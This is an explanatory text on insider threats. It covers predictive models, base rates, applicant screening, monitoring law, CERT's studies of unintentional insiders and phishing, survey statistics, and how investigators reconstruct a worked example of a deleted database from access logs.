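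We can't place the critical pathway score in this table using only the pilot averages of 14.8 and 51.7, because its accuracy also depends on the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within each group. Suppose that scores in each group follow a bell curve and that the company investigates everyone above 40 points. If the standard deviation is 8 points, the company would catch 93% of attackers and raise about 8 false alarms among the 10,000 staff. If it is 15 points, the company would catch 78% and raise about 465 false alarms.

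A single warning sign is certain to do worse than the imaginary test. Shaw and Lenzenweger cite an estimate that one American in ten has a personality disorder. At that rate, flagging every employee with a personality disorder would give the company about 1,000 names, and 99% of the alarms would be false even if all 10 attackers were among them.

Some newer items on the pathway have the same weakness. Shaw has added organizational stressors, such as mergers and redundancies, and community stressors, such as the Covid pandemic. These may help explain why more people misbehave in a bad year, but an event that affects everybody at once raises everyone's score, so it does little to distinguish attackers from their colleagues.

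The calculation depends heavily on what the company is looking for, though. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security firm DTEX that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property with them. If that is right, the imaginary test would raise about 14 true alarms and one false alarm for every 100 departing employees. DTEX sells products for detecting insiders, so its figure may be high, but even at a rate of 2%, about two in three alarms would be correct. Checking what people copy in their last weeks therefore makes far more sense than searching the whole workforce for future saboteurs.

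### One path or several

Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". A group of researchers who draw on social and organizational psychology disagree. They think that ordinary processes, such as rationalizing a small breach or feeling loyal to two groups at once, can produce insiders too, and they describe three motivational pathways:

- On the unintentional path, employees are committed to the organization but fail to follow its security rules.
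- On the ambivalent path, employees have mixed feelings about the organization or loyalties elsewhere.
- On the intentional path, they mean to act against it, whether for their own gain, for revenge or to help some other group.

People can move from one path to another. The researchers place Reality Winner on the ambivalent path. She was a National Security Agency contractor who leaked a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. She disliked her job, had failed to get fieldwork abroad, and had complained that the office televisions always showed Fox News. The case of Deniss Metsavas, an Estonian army officer, is harder to explain with any theory that starts from a troubled employee. In 2007 Russian agents showed him a video of a sexual encounter and accused him of rape, and he spied for them under that threat.

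Coercion of this kind might leave few signs of disgruntlement at work, which is a good reason to doubt that one profile covers every insider. Winner's case is weaker evidence, because it could also fit the critical pathway, with the failed application as a stressor and the complaint as a concerning behaviour. The researchers who propose several paths accept that they can't settle a person's motives from published cases, because that would require measurements made at the time.

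Shaw and Lenzenweger concede that different routes can lead to the same act and that disgruntlement drives only some insiders. But they add that insiders who acted out of greed or ideology had nearly always become disgruntled as well, especially if one looks beyond the obvious factors. This claim is difficult to test, because anyone who looks hard enough will find disgruntlement in most people's careers.

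Having several paths does not make prediction easier. The rival researchers suggest a hypothetical link between low conscientiousness and unintentional harm, and between high conscientiousness and deliberate attacks. If so, an employer screening for the trait would have to worry about people at either end of the scale.

### Screening applicants

Employers could try to apply the pathway before hiring. In 2019 Baweja and colleagues examined whether the US Defense Department should extend psychological screening to all applicants, including civilians and contractors. They reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine psychologists who were experts in assessment. The preface to their report describes the critical pathway as a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model, which makes it less useful to policymakers.

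Baweja and colleagues concluded that screening everyone was "premature", even though they thought the evidence that predispositions are relevant to insider attacks was "unequivocal". Both judgments can be right, because a trait that is more common among attackers can still be too common among other people to be useful for screening. They named introversion and narcissism as traits that would produce many false positives. They also pointed out that most of the evidence comes from case studies, which can't show how strong the association is, and that nobody knows what level of a trait should cause concern.

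Baweja and colleagues also cite research that between 24% and 50% of job applicants deliberately distort their answers to look better, and someone trying to infiltrate an organization would have more reason to do so than most. Some questionnaires include scales that detect implausible answers. Alternatively, a clinician could rate each applicant with the security scale that Marin-Avellan and colleagues studied, but that takes three to three and a half hours per person, or at least 30,000 hours for 10,000 applicants.

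Screening can also damage morale and recruitment, and people who fear for their jobs may avoid treatment for mental illness. Shaw tells security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a potential insider. His advice is reasonable, since he knows of insiders who acted despite therapy, but a manager who applied it clumsily would give staff a good reason to hide their therapy.

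All nine experts nevertheless wanted the department to screen more people than it did. Baweja and colleagues recommend starting with those whose seniority or access makes them most dangerous, then using the results to choose a smaller group for fuller evaluation. They would also assess people later in their careers when a colleague or supervisor raises a concern, because risk changes over time. The base-rate calculation supports starting with people who have dangerous access, at least for sabotage, since most of the saboteurs in CERT's files had privileged access from the start. The Department of Energy already gives people who work with or guard special nuclear material a detailed psychological evaluation, and at one site they have an examination every year.

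### Watching employees

The remaining stages of the pathway happen after hiring, so an employer who wants to follow them has to collect information about its staff, which the law limits. Gelman and colleagues report that New York requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring, and that both New York and Illinois restrict employers' access to workers' personal online accounts. A Maine law enacted in 2026 also requires notice and limits monitoring in employees' homes. An employer that breaks the rules can also lose the use of its evidence in court. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp*, a federal court in New York refused to let the company use emails it had taken from an employee's personal accounts without authorization.

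Most of the abuses that Gelman and colleagues describe come from monitoring productivity. Barclays tracked how long people worked at their desks, and the French data protection authority fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million over data from warehouse workers' handheld scanners. The H&M case is the closest to the critical pathway. Managers at its Nuremberg site kept records of employees' health, time off and family problems, much the same information that an analyst looking for predispositions and personal stressors would want. The records came to light when they were accidentally exposed on a network drive, and a German data protection authority fined the company €35.3 million.

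Gelman and colleagues recommend that detection tools use only work-related behaviour and exclude personality traits, protected status and personal activities. A company following this advice would lose most of the pathway's first stage and much of its second, but would keep warnings about access, such as someone trying to open files beyond their permissions. The loss is probably small, because the evidence for screening on personality is weak. Gelman and colleagues also warn that collecting too much data produces so many alerts that analysts miss the important ones. They reviewed existing literature and collected no data, so their suggestion that telling staff about monitoring will reduce careless behaviour still needs testing.

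An investigation can itself provoke an attack. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company fired him for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. In the imaginary company, about 100 people who had planned no attack would come under suspicion, and a heavy-handed interview would give each of them a new stressor. Quietly checking whether they still need all of their access would do much less damage.

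### Explaining an attack afterwards

Shaw says the pathway may be useful because it can "tell a story about the evolution of insider risk" that makes sense to practitioners. That is a reasonable aim after an attack, but explaining an attack is a different task from predicting one. To predict Manning's leak, an officer would have had to pick her out from thousands of soldiers with bad childhoods and disciplinary records. After the leak, investigators knew whom to study and could search her whole life for whatever seemed to lead to it.

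The base rate also changes once something has happened. When the retailer loses its database, the investigator can focus on the few of its 10,000 employees who could have issued the command, and the main question about the administrator is whether she meant to do it. The relevant base rate is then how often a deleted database turns out to be sabotage rather than a mistake. The small chance that a random employee is a saboteur has little bearing on her intent.

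Suppose the investigator then finds messages in which the administrator complains about her manager and her missing bonus. They fit the pathway well, but if 80% of saboteurs have a grievance and so do 40% of the administrators who delete things through carelessness, the messages are only twice as likely under sabotage as under carelessness. They would be even weaker evidence if the whole department lost its bonus. A message telling a friend on Thursday that she planned to wipe the database on Friday would be much stronger evidence of sabotage, because someone who deletes a database by accident would very rarely have sent one.

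## Insiders who cause harm without meaning to

CERT's main repository contains few cases of insiders who did damage by mistake, so CERT studied them separately, publishing one study in 2013 and two more in 2014. The researchers had to gather new cases, mostly from public sources, because employers seldom report these incidents and existing reports lack detail.

### A definition in four parts

The CERT Insider Threat Team's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) repeats the definition from the 2013 study. Someone is an unintentional insider threat if all of the following are true:

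1. They are a current or former employee, contractor or business partner.
2. They have, or once had, authorized access to the organization's network, systems or data.
3. They did something, or failed to do something, without malicious intent.
4. In this way they harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organization's information or systems, or made serious harm of that kind much more likely.

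Information loses confidentiality when the wrong people see it, integrity when it is no longer correct, and availability when the people who need it can't get it. An employee who leaves an unencrypted laptop on a train meets the fourth condition even if the finder wipes the machine without looking at the files.

In the second study, the team widened the fourth condition to cover other assets, such as financial systems. It also added the word "unwittingly", because these insiders largely don't know or understand the effect of what they do.

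The new word makes it unclear whether the definition covers people who break rules on purpose. Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues (2014), in *Unintentional Insider Threat*, say that malicious intent requires an intention to cause harm. Their example is a guard who doesn't check every badge and so lets in someone who sets the building on fire. He knowingly broke a rule, but they count him as non-malicious because he didn't mean to admit an arsonist. Yet the fourth condition also covers people who make harm more likely, and a guard must know that skipping badge checks does this, since his job is to stop intruders. Read strictly, the revised definition leaves him out because he raised the risk wittingly. The 2013 version had no such gap. CERT surely means to include him, so the most sensible reading is that the insider must be unwitting about the harm that follows but may be aware of the risk.

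### The first 35 cases

Greitzer and colleagues sorted their cases into four types. Only 35 had enough information to analyse.

| Type | What happened | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure | Someone posted sensitive information online, mishandled it or sent it to the wrong person | 49% |
| Lost devices | Someone lost or discarded a laptop, phone or memory stick, or a thief took it | 28% |
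| Deception by outsiders | A phishing email or a planted USB stick let in an outsider, who then used malicious software | 17% |
| Lost records | Someone lost or discarded paper records, or a thief took them | 6% |

Release over the internet accounted for 23% of the cases and email for 20%. Greitzer and colleagues call their results preliminary, but they also conclude that organizations urgently need to handle devices and paper better, because losses of these account for about a third of the cases (12 of 35). Even if the 35 cases were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half, and incidents that reach the news are not a random sample.

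The four types cover all 35 cases, but the retailer's accidental deletion would fit none of them. Although CERT's definition includes loss of availability, its incident types mostly describe information reaching the wrong people, probably because those incidents are more likely to become public. Companies often have a legal duty to announce a leak of personal data, but they can usually keep quiet about deleting their own data and restoring a backup.

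### How errors happen

To explain such incidents, Greitzer and colleagues reviewed research on human error. Four of the factors they discuss apply directly to the retailer's administrator.

The stress of a heavy workload narrows attention and reduces working memory, so an administrator under pressure may not notice which window she is typing in. People with too much to do also lower their standards and drop some steps, including critical security steps, so the same administrator might skip the review. Overwork can thus produce both the accidental version of the deletion and the negligent one, and an investigator who finds that she was overworked still can't tell which it was.

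Poor interfaces make the right action hard to see or tiresome to carry out. Users often overlook security warnings, and they are even less likely to notice when a sign of safety, such as the padlock icon in a browser, is missing. Many can't tell a fake error message from a real one. Some are so annoyed by pop-ups that they click fake ones to get rid of them. People also tend to avoid tools that are hard to use, which is a serious problem when the tool provides security.

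People misjudge risk by overestimating the chance of spectacular incidents and neglecting dull ones. They may also give more weight to the size of a possible loss than to its probability. Experience can make this worse. Suppose one delete command in 100 contains an error that a reviewer would catch. An administrator who skips 50 reviews has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and she may reasonably, though wrongly, conclude that the reviews are a waste of time.

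Fatigue makes all kinds of error more likely. The shorter paper version of CERT's phishing study, also called *Unintentional Insider Threats*, gives the example of an employee who worked late into the night on her company's quarterly forecast, then emailed the spreadsheet to a writer at the industry's largest trade magazine instead of to her boss. She discovered the mistake in the morning when she saw the writer's reply, and told her boss immediately.

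These mechanisms are plausible, but the 35 cases do not show how often each one operated. The mechanisms come from the earlier research, much of it on phishing or on human performance in general. The CERT Insider Threat Team tells readers to take "contributing factor" to mean a *potential* contributing factor, since its research generally has not shown causes. Tiredness and overwork are also too common to predict who will make the next mistake, just as lateness is too common to predict who will be the next saboteur.

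An employer can prevent some mistakes without predicting who will make them. Greitzer and colleagues recommend reducing time pressure, making software easier to use, and adding automatic safeguards, such as the ability to wipe a lost device remotely.

Their idea of finding risk-takers by counting the kinds of words people use is much weaker. They admit that nobody has established whether it works for individuals. They call it non-intrusive because it involves no psychological testing, but employees may find it intrusive for an employer to analyse their messages to infer their character.

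### Phishing, 2014

For the 2014 work on phishing, CERT replaced its category for deception by outsiders. The old category covered only attacks that used malicious software, and the team had found that many attackers used a password the victim gave them. The new category covers both, and it applied to 44 of the 110 cases CERT had by then. Of those 44, 23 involved malicious software and the other 21 involved stolen credentials.

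The CERT Insider Threat Team describes the simplest kind of attack in five steps. The attacker researches possible victims, prepares a fake message or website, sends it out, waits for a response, and then uses whatever it provides. In one case, a doctor received an email that appeared to come from his employer's IT department and supplied his login details. The attackers may have seen patients' clinical records.

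In a multi-stage attack, the attacker uses the first victim's access to find and deceive someone more useful, or to move to other systems. At one government body, an employee opened a malicious email, and the attackers stole the employee's username and password. They later used the stolen login to get into the employee's computer remotely, moved from there to systems that held the Social Security numbers of millions of people, and took about 8.2 gigabytes of data. The organization had not encrypted the personal data or required a second proof of identity at login, so the employee's mistake was only one of several failures.

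Nineteen of the 23 malicious-software cases had more than one stage. The two versions of the study differ on the 21 credential cases. The technical note counts 15 single-stage cases among all 44, which would mean that 11 of the credential cases were single-stage. *Unintentional Insider Threats*, the paper version, counts 15 among the credential cases alone. The paper's count fits better with the statement in both versions that most credential cases had a single stage. On either count, most of the 44 attacks had several stages, so the account that copies the data may not belong to the person who made the original mistake.

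The researchers warn that case studies can't support general conclusions, and that their sample was too small to show differences between industries. Studies that count responses give better evidence about who falls for phishing, and Greitzer and colleagues found rates between 3% and 11% in such studies. Even at 3%, an attacker who writes to 100 employees has about a 95% chance of at least one response, if each person decides independently, so it is hard to treat a single click as proof of unusual carelessness. Attackers also use channels such as voice calls and text messages, for which the typical success rate was 40% higher than for email in simulated attacks covered by Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

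CERT's most useful recommendation may be a confidential database where organizations would report their own unintentional incidents, much as hospitals and factories track near misses. The case of the employee who sent her forecast to a journalist is a good argument for it, because her admission let the company act the next morning.

### Breaking a rule without meaning harm

The guard who skips badge checks commits a non-malicious violation, and "unintentional" describes such violations poorly. Three imaginary examples show how much these violations can differ.

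| Who | What the person wants | How harm could follow |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse lets a colleague use her login | To treat a patient without waiting for a new session | The colleague opens or changes something she shouldn't, and the log names the nurse |
| An engineer disables an alert | To stop false alarms interrupting his work | The fault that the alert detects occurs, and nobody notices |
| An employee pastes company code into a public chatbot | To fix a bug before a deadline | An outside company receives the code as soon as she presses the key |

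The nurse intends no harm to patients, so "unintentional" suits a mistake her colleague makes while using the account. It suits the false log entry much less well, because she chose to let someone else act under her name and an inaccurate record is the direct result.

The engineer's choice is closer to a gamble. If the alert goes off wrongly 50 times a day, he may even be right that the system is safer when he can concentrate. But he knows which warning he has given up. If an outage follows, he did not intend it but he did accept the risk, and a strict reading of CERT's revised definition would exclude him.

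The employee with the code is the hardest to classify. Her nearest category in CERT's scheme is accidental disclosure, but she sent the code to the chatbot on purpose. She probably didn't think of this as giving company property to an outsider. If her employer had a clear rule against sending code to chatbots and she knew the rule, she was negligent. If there was no rule, she didn't violate anything, but she misunderstood what happens to text after she submits it.

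"Non-malicious" describes all three people better than "unintentional", because it rules out only the wish to harm. The difference affects the remedy. Training can help someone who doesn't recognise a phishing email, but the nurse already knows she shouldn't share her login. If people skip security steps when they are overloaded, a faster login for the nurse and fewer false alarms for the engineer would probably help more than another course. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) includes staff who break security policies "to simplify tasks" among five signs that an organization is at risk.

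Unapproved use of AI tools, often called "shadow AI", was the third most common non-malicious insider action in 2025, according to Verizon data from software that detects sensitive data leaving company devices. Its share of such actions had quadrupled in a year. People submitted source code to outside AI models more often than any other type of data.

Verizon also reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts. If both figures describe the same workforce, about three in ten employees use AI at work through an account their employer doesn't control. This is so common that it is almost no evidence of an employee's intentions.

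Many employees may not know the limits on using AI tools. In a survey by the Ponemon Institute, described in DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year as AI Creates New* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that unauthorized AI use was letting data leave unseen, but only 18% had fully integrated AI governance into their insider risk programmes. The other 82% may still have had rules about chatbots, but those rules could easily be unclear. Banning the tools may not work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, the survey report warns that blocking AI tools merely encourages staff to use different ones.

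### How common these incidents are

The most widely quoted figures on insider incidents come from the same survey. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organizations, which had a total of 7,490 incidents. DTEX sponsored the work. In the report, negligent employees account for 53% of incidents, malicious insiders for 27%, and outsiders who stole an employee's credentials for 20%.

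Press accounts disagree about what those percentages measure. Infosecurity Magazine treats all three as shares of the $19.5 million that the average organization lost in a year. Security Buzz's *AI Is Reshaping Risk Faster Than Strategy Can Catch Up* also gives 53% as a share of losses. But the institute's own summary, Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), explicitly calls them percentages of incidents. The other numbers in the summary make it possible to check:

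| | Published split | Incidents per organization | Share of incidents | Annual cost per organization | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 53% | 13.8 | 54% | $10.3 million | 53% |
| Malicious | 27% | 6.3 | 25% | $4.7 million | 24% |
| Stolen credentials | 20% | 5.3 | 21% | $4.5 million | 23% |

The percentages are therefore shares of incidents. Negligence also accounts for 53% of the cost, which probably explains the confusion, but the other two percentages don't match their categories' shares of the cost. For example, 20% of $19.5 million is $3.9 million, not $4.5 million.

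The match with incidents is only approximate, and the totals don't quite agree. An average of 25.4 incidents at 354 organizations would make almost 9,000, not 7,490. The discrepancy was larger in an earlier edition, Ponemon (2020), which gave a frequency of 3.2 incidents per organization but a total of 4,716 incidents at 204 organizations, or about 23 each. The figures are good enough to show that negligence is the largest group, but not to support comparisons of small differences between groups or years.

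The survey's "negligent" group also includes people who made honest mistakes. DTEX describes it as covering "negligent or mistaken employees", so both the administrator who skipped the review and the one who typed in the wrong window would belong to it. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show how many people knowingly broke a rule. It also depends on how each organization's staff classified their own incidents.

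The 2026 edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report seems to give a very different picture. Of the more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches it covers, only 8% were "miscellaneous errors" and 3% were "privilege misuse", which is abuse of legitimate access. System intrusion, meaning mostly attacks by outsiders, accounted for 61%.

Most of the gap comes from the denominator. The Ponemon Institute counts only incidents it classes as insider-related, whereas Verizon counts every breach, including ransomware attacks in which no insider did anything. The two sources look much more alike if we leave outsiders out of both. Errors then outnumber misuse by 8 to 3 in Verizon's data, and negligence outnumbers malice by 53 to 27 in Ponemon's survey. In Verizon's two previous editions, the figures were 12% to 7% and 25% to 8%. Mistakes and carelessness are therefore about two to three times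 as common as deliberate misuse in these data. The comparison is rough, since someone can misuse access without malice, as the nurse did.

The definitions differ too. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorized party obtained data. The retailer's deleted database would be an incident but not a breach, and so would an unencrypted laptop that nobody is known to have opened. Ponemon Institute counts any event that diminishes an organization's core data, networks or systems, which includes the deletion. It also counts stolen credentials as an insider problem, while Verizon mostly classes breaches that begin with a stolen password as intrusion or social engineering, so an employee who gave away her password would usually appear only in Ponemon's insider figures.

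Finally, the data come from different sources. The survey asked staff at organizations that had suffered at least one material insider event, so it excludes firms without one. Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Companies call in such contributors for ransomware but seldom for an email sent to the wrong customer.

Verizon found that insiders were involved in 44% of breaches in public administration, and it attributes this unusually high rate to errors, especially misdirected mail, as well as intentional mishandling of data. Outsiders account for 100% of the 7,152 breaches it lists at small and medium-sized businesses. Employees of small businesses presumably send emails to the wrong person about as often as civil servants do, but hardly anyone reports it.

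## Reconstructing an incident from access logs

Investigators have to establish what happened and who did it before they can ask whether that person meant to do damage. In the retailer's case, they start with only the database's entry for the 18:51 delete command. Everything else has to come from other systems, most of which exist to do things like open doors or pay staff.

### What each record can prove

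| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Login log | An account signed in at a certain time from a certain machine | Who typed the password |
| Remote-access log | An account connected from outside, and from which network address | Who was at the keyboard |
| Door badge record | A card opened a door | Who carried the card, or who followed them in |
| File or database audit | An account opened, changed or deleted certain data | Any activity that its settings leave out, which often includes reading |
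| Code history | Which version of a script existed, and the name attached to each change | That the named person made the change. In Git, the most widely used system, the author's own computer supplies the name and time |
| Cloud audit trail | Changes to accounts, permissions and services | Under default settings, often what happened to individual pieces of data |
| Work ticket | Someone asked for a job, and someone accepted it | That the person did that job and nothing else |
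| Personnel record | The date of an appraisal, dismissal or holiday | Anything the person did on a computer |

Gardner and colleagues list 40 kinds of record that can help an organization detect insiders, and many are more useful in pairs. If a log shows a new administrator account that nobody requested through a help-desk ticket, someone may have created a backdoor. A ticket can also show that a deletion was part of someone's assigned work, though not that the person deleted the right thing.

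What a cloud audit trail records depends heavily on its settings. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a trail called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, it logs management events, such as a change to someone's permissions, by default. Customers have to turn on logging for data events, such as the deletion of one item from a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database, and AWS warns that this can cost extra. A script that deleted a million items one at a time could therefore leave no record of the deletions in the default trail.

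Many other systems also don't log reads, because people read data far more often than they change it and the logs would be enormous. So when investigators find no entry for an action, they have to check whether the system would have recorded it. The database administrator often knows the logging settings best, but in this case the administrator is the suspect.

### Preserving copies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* tells investigators to list the possible sources of data and decide which to collect first. They should consider how valuable each source is likely to be, how soon its data will disappear and how much effort it will take to collect.

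At the retailer, the administrator's computer comes near the top of the list. If it is still running, its open windows and network connections will disappear when someone switches it off, so investigators should photograph the screen before touching anything. Logs on a disk last longer, but many systems overwrite old entries as new ones arrive.

The investigators then copy each source and compute a message digest, a short string calculated from the data, for both the original and the copy. Changing a single character would change the digest, so matching digests show that the copy is exact. The investigators lock the original away, work only on the copy, and keep a record, called the chain of custody, of who handled the evidence, when, and what they did with it. When it is unclear whether a case will lead to a court or a disciplinary hearing, NIST generally advises preserving the evidence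 anyway. This suits the retailer, because what looks like a mistake on Friday night may look deliberate by Tuesday.

Preserving evidence can conflict with getting the business running again. Restoring a backup onto the damaged server would destroy whatever traces the deletion left there, but the retailer could lose a lot of orders if the server stays offline for hours while someone copies its disks. If the retailer has another server, restoring the backup there avoids both problems. Investigators may also want to turn on more detailed logging, but NIST cautions that doing this after an incident can alter evidence and alert an intruder.

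NIST also suggests that the database administrator can help by explaining how the server works, which is good advice when an outsider caused the damage. Here the administrator is the suspect, so the retailer should ask another administrator or a contractor, and should not let her collect the evidence.

### Records the suspect could edit

A digest computed on Monday can show that nobody has changed the copy since then, but not whether someone edited the log over the weekend. Gardner and colleagues point out that administrators can usually hide their actions by logging in as other people, changing system logs and falsifying monitoring reports. They also cite an analysis of 50 cases in which insiders stole intellectual property. Only six of the files contained clear information about how the insider had concealed the theft, so we don't know how often insiders tamper with logs.

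The usual defence is to send a copy of every log entry immediately to a central server that the administrators under scrutiny can't control. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from eight other countries, recommends letting only people with a justified need change or delete these logs, and keeping them on a separate network. AWS offers a check that detects whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since CloudTrail delivered it, but the check can't reveal events that CloudTrail never logged.

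Small companies find this harder. If a firm has only one administrator, she probably set up the logging too. Gardner and colleagues suggest giving the logs to a manager or an outside reviewer and making sure the administrator has no control over the auditing.

The retailer's investigators should therefore list everyone who could have edited each log. Even if the suspect could edit the log that contains the delete command, the command is still evidence against her, because she is unlikely to have forged an entry against herself. A colleague with the same permissions could have forged it, though. The lack of other suspicious entries in that log is very weak evidence that she did nothing else, because she could have removed them.

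### Clocks and time zones

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that all systems use the same trustworthy time source and record time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no time zones or daylight saving. Few companies manage this for every system, and door locks are an obvious place for it to fail.

Suppose the retailer is in London and the deletion happened in June, when London is one hour ahead of UTC. The database recorded the delete command at 17:51 UTC, which is 18:51 in London. The door system, which uses London time, recorded the administrator's card leaving the building at 18:49. If both times are right, she left two minutes before her account deleted the database, and the investigators should be looking for an intruder.

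To check the door clock, an investigator swipes a test card and compares the recorded time with an accurate clock. The door clock is six minutes slow. If it was equally slow on Friday, she left at 18:55, four minutes after the deletion. But someone may have adjusted it since then, so a better check uses an event that two systems recorded that evening. For example, if the guard locked up at 20:00 according to an accurate alarm system and at 19:54 according to the door system, the door clock was six minutes slow on Friday too.

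CloudTrail's log files don't list events in any specific order, so investigators need to sort even accurate entries before reading them as a sequence. Some logs record when a command started and others when it finished, so a slow deletion can appear to come after its effects.

### From an account to a person

In NIST's example of combining logs, a network sensor links an event to a machine, the machine's audit log links it to a user account, and another log on the machine shows what the account did. Linking the account to a person is harder, because many of the saboteurs in CERT's files logged in as somebody else.

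Stolen passwords are the most familiar problem. Gardner and colleagues recommend comparing logins with door records. If someone logs in at a desk while the account owner's card is outside the building, or remotely while the card is inside, another person may be using the account. The Australian Signals Directorate adds "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. It accepts that such oddities can be legitimate. A phone and an office computer can appear to be in different countries if one of them connects through a relay abroad. Door records don't help with people who work from home.

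In one of CERT's cases, a dismissed software developer broke into 24 of his former company's user accounts, and investigators relying on usernames alone could have suspected the people whose accounts he used. The company hadn't changed the password he knew for a shared account, which he used to get into the others. An employee noticed a login to her computer under her username from a few hours earlier, which she hadn't made. Security staff at the developer's new employer then traced the intrusions to his laptop.

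When an administrator account is shared, everyone who knows the password is a possible suspect, including people who have left the company. Some companies keep these passwords in a system that records who retrieved each one and when. Without such a record, investigators have to work from which machine made the connection and who was near it.

Scheduled jobs cause the opposite problem, because the account belongs to the person but she may not have been there. If an administrator schedules a script to run every night, the log will show her name at 02:00 while she is asleep, and perhaps for years after she leaves. Regular times and a missing login both suggest a scheduled job. Investigators then need to find out who last changed the job or its script, since it may have been someone else. AI agents that act with an employee's permissions can also make it unclear who did what, according to a sponsored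 post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors.

### When no log exists

Sometimes the system has already deleted the log an investigator needs. The Australian Signals Directorate says that default retention periods are often too short, and that organizations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. AWS CloudTrail's built-in event history covers 90 days and, according to *Working with CloudTrail event history*, shows only management events. A customer who wants a longer or fuller record has to set one up before the incident.

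Ninety days of access logs is too short a history even for investigating insiders who are about to leave. Gardner and colleagues say that malicious insiders often act within 90 days of their termination, and they advise checking at least the previous 90 days of activity when someone resigns. If the company starts checking a month after the resignation, its logs no longer cover the first 30 of those 90 days.

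Copying is even harder to reconstruct because an ordinary Windows file system keeps no record of it. In *Detecting Data Theft Using Stochastic Forensics*, Grier (2011) proposed a way to infer it from timestamps. The method looks for statistical patterns across many files when no single file carries a trace.

Windows records when someone last accessed each file and folder. Grier's experiments on Windows XP showed that copying a file doesn't update the file's access time, but copying a folder updates the access times of that folder and every folder inside it, because the system has to read each folder's list of contents. In ordinary work, by contrast, people use a few folders constantly and leave most of the others alone for months.

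Suppose someone copies a large folder on 1 March. From then on, every folder that was inside it will have a last-access time of 1 March or later, since normal use only moves access times forward. Weeks later, many of these folders will still have exactly that date because nobody has opened them since. Grier calls this pattern a cutoff cluster.

To measure it for a suspected time *t*, count the folders that existed before *t* in three groups: *B* for those last accessed before *t*, *D* for those last accessed in a short period starting at *t*, and *A* for those accessed since. Grier suggests a period of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. The score is 0 if *B* is more than 0, and otherwise

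*D* / (*D* + *A*).

If 350 of 1,000 folders have the suspected date and people have opened the other 650 since, the score is 0.35. If even one folder has an older date, the score is 0, because copying everything would have updated that folder too. A single hidden folder that the copying skipped would make the score 0, so investigators have to filter such folders out first.

Grier first simulated two folders, each with 1,000 items and about 100 accesses a day, and copied one of them on day 200. By day 300, users had accessed more than half of the items in each folder within the previous two weeks, but the cluster of access times from day 200 was still clearly visible in the copied folder.

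He then used the method in a real investigation, where someone suspected that a thief had copied a folder 30 to 60 days earlier. The suspect folder contained about 6,000 subfolders and scored above 0.3 for a date about 50 days back. More than 50,000 files in it had gone unopened since at least ten days before that date, so ordinary use was unlikely to have touched every subfolder. Three other folders scored 0 throughout the previous six months. A fifth, which nobody suspected, scored above 0.9 for a date about 70 days back, and after further investigation this turned out to be authorized copying.

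The authorized copy scored much higher than the suspected theft because the score depends on how many folders people have opened since the copying, not on who did it or whether it was allowed. Grier reports only that the method supported the suspicion of theft, so the case doesn't confirm that the method was right. He wanted to run blinded trials on real file systems, but the standard test datasets didn't record when anyone had copied the files.

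False alarms can also come from anything else that reads every folder, such as a virus scan, a search or a command that lists all the contents. Grier thinks that details such as speed and the order of access might distinguish these from copying, but he hadn't yet used the method that way. Some versions of Windows don't update access times by default. On others, looking at a file's access time in Windows Explorer can reset it to the current time, so a careless investigator could erase the pattern. Grier considers the absence of a cluster strong evidence that nobody copied the whole folder, but a thief who picked out 20 valuable files would leave no cluster.

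### The deleted database in ten entries

The retailer's investigators can now merge their records. In this invented version, administrators connect to every database through a single server, called a gateway. The live database and the test copy have the same name but sit on different servers, and the clean-up script deletes the database on whichever server the administrator's window is connected to. All times are in London time, and the investigators have already corrected the door clock.

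| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 5 June | Personnel file | The administrator receives a poor appraisal |
| Tue 9 June, 10:12 | Work ticket | Her manager asks her to empty the test copy, and the ticket is still open |
| Thu 11 June, 16:20 | Code history | Someone saves the deletion script under her name |
| Fri 12 June, 02:00 | Backup log | The nightly backup of the live database fails because the backup disk is full |
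| 08:57 | Door record | Her card enters the building |
| 17:00–18:00 | Gateway log | No entries for any user |
| 17:42 | Database audit | Her account connects to the live database through the gateway |
| 18:36 | Workstation log | Someone unlocks her computer with her password and her security key, a small device that plugs into it |
| 18:51 | Database audit | Her account deletes the live database over the 17:42 connection |
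| 18:55 | Door record | Her card leaves the building |

What happened is fairly clear. The database audit stores the text of each command, and the delete command includes the same comment, with the ticket's number, as the script. The command therefore came from the script or a copy of it. The ticket asked for the test copy to be emptied, but the live database was deleted and the test copy is still full.

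Because of the failed backup, the retailer loses about 41 hours of orders instead of about 17. The newest good backup dates from 02:00 on Thursday. The backup disk had been filling up for weeks, and nobody had changed the backup settings, so there is no sign that anyone arranged the failure.

The missing hour makes it harder to work out who ran the script. Every administrator's connection appears in the database as coming from the gateway. The gateway's log would normally show which computer was on the other end, but it has no entries for 17:42, when the connection opened. The office firewall, which a different team runs, recorded one connection from the administrator's computer to the gateway, lasting from 17:42 until 18:53. No other computer connected to the gateway within five minutes of 17:42.

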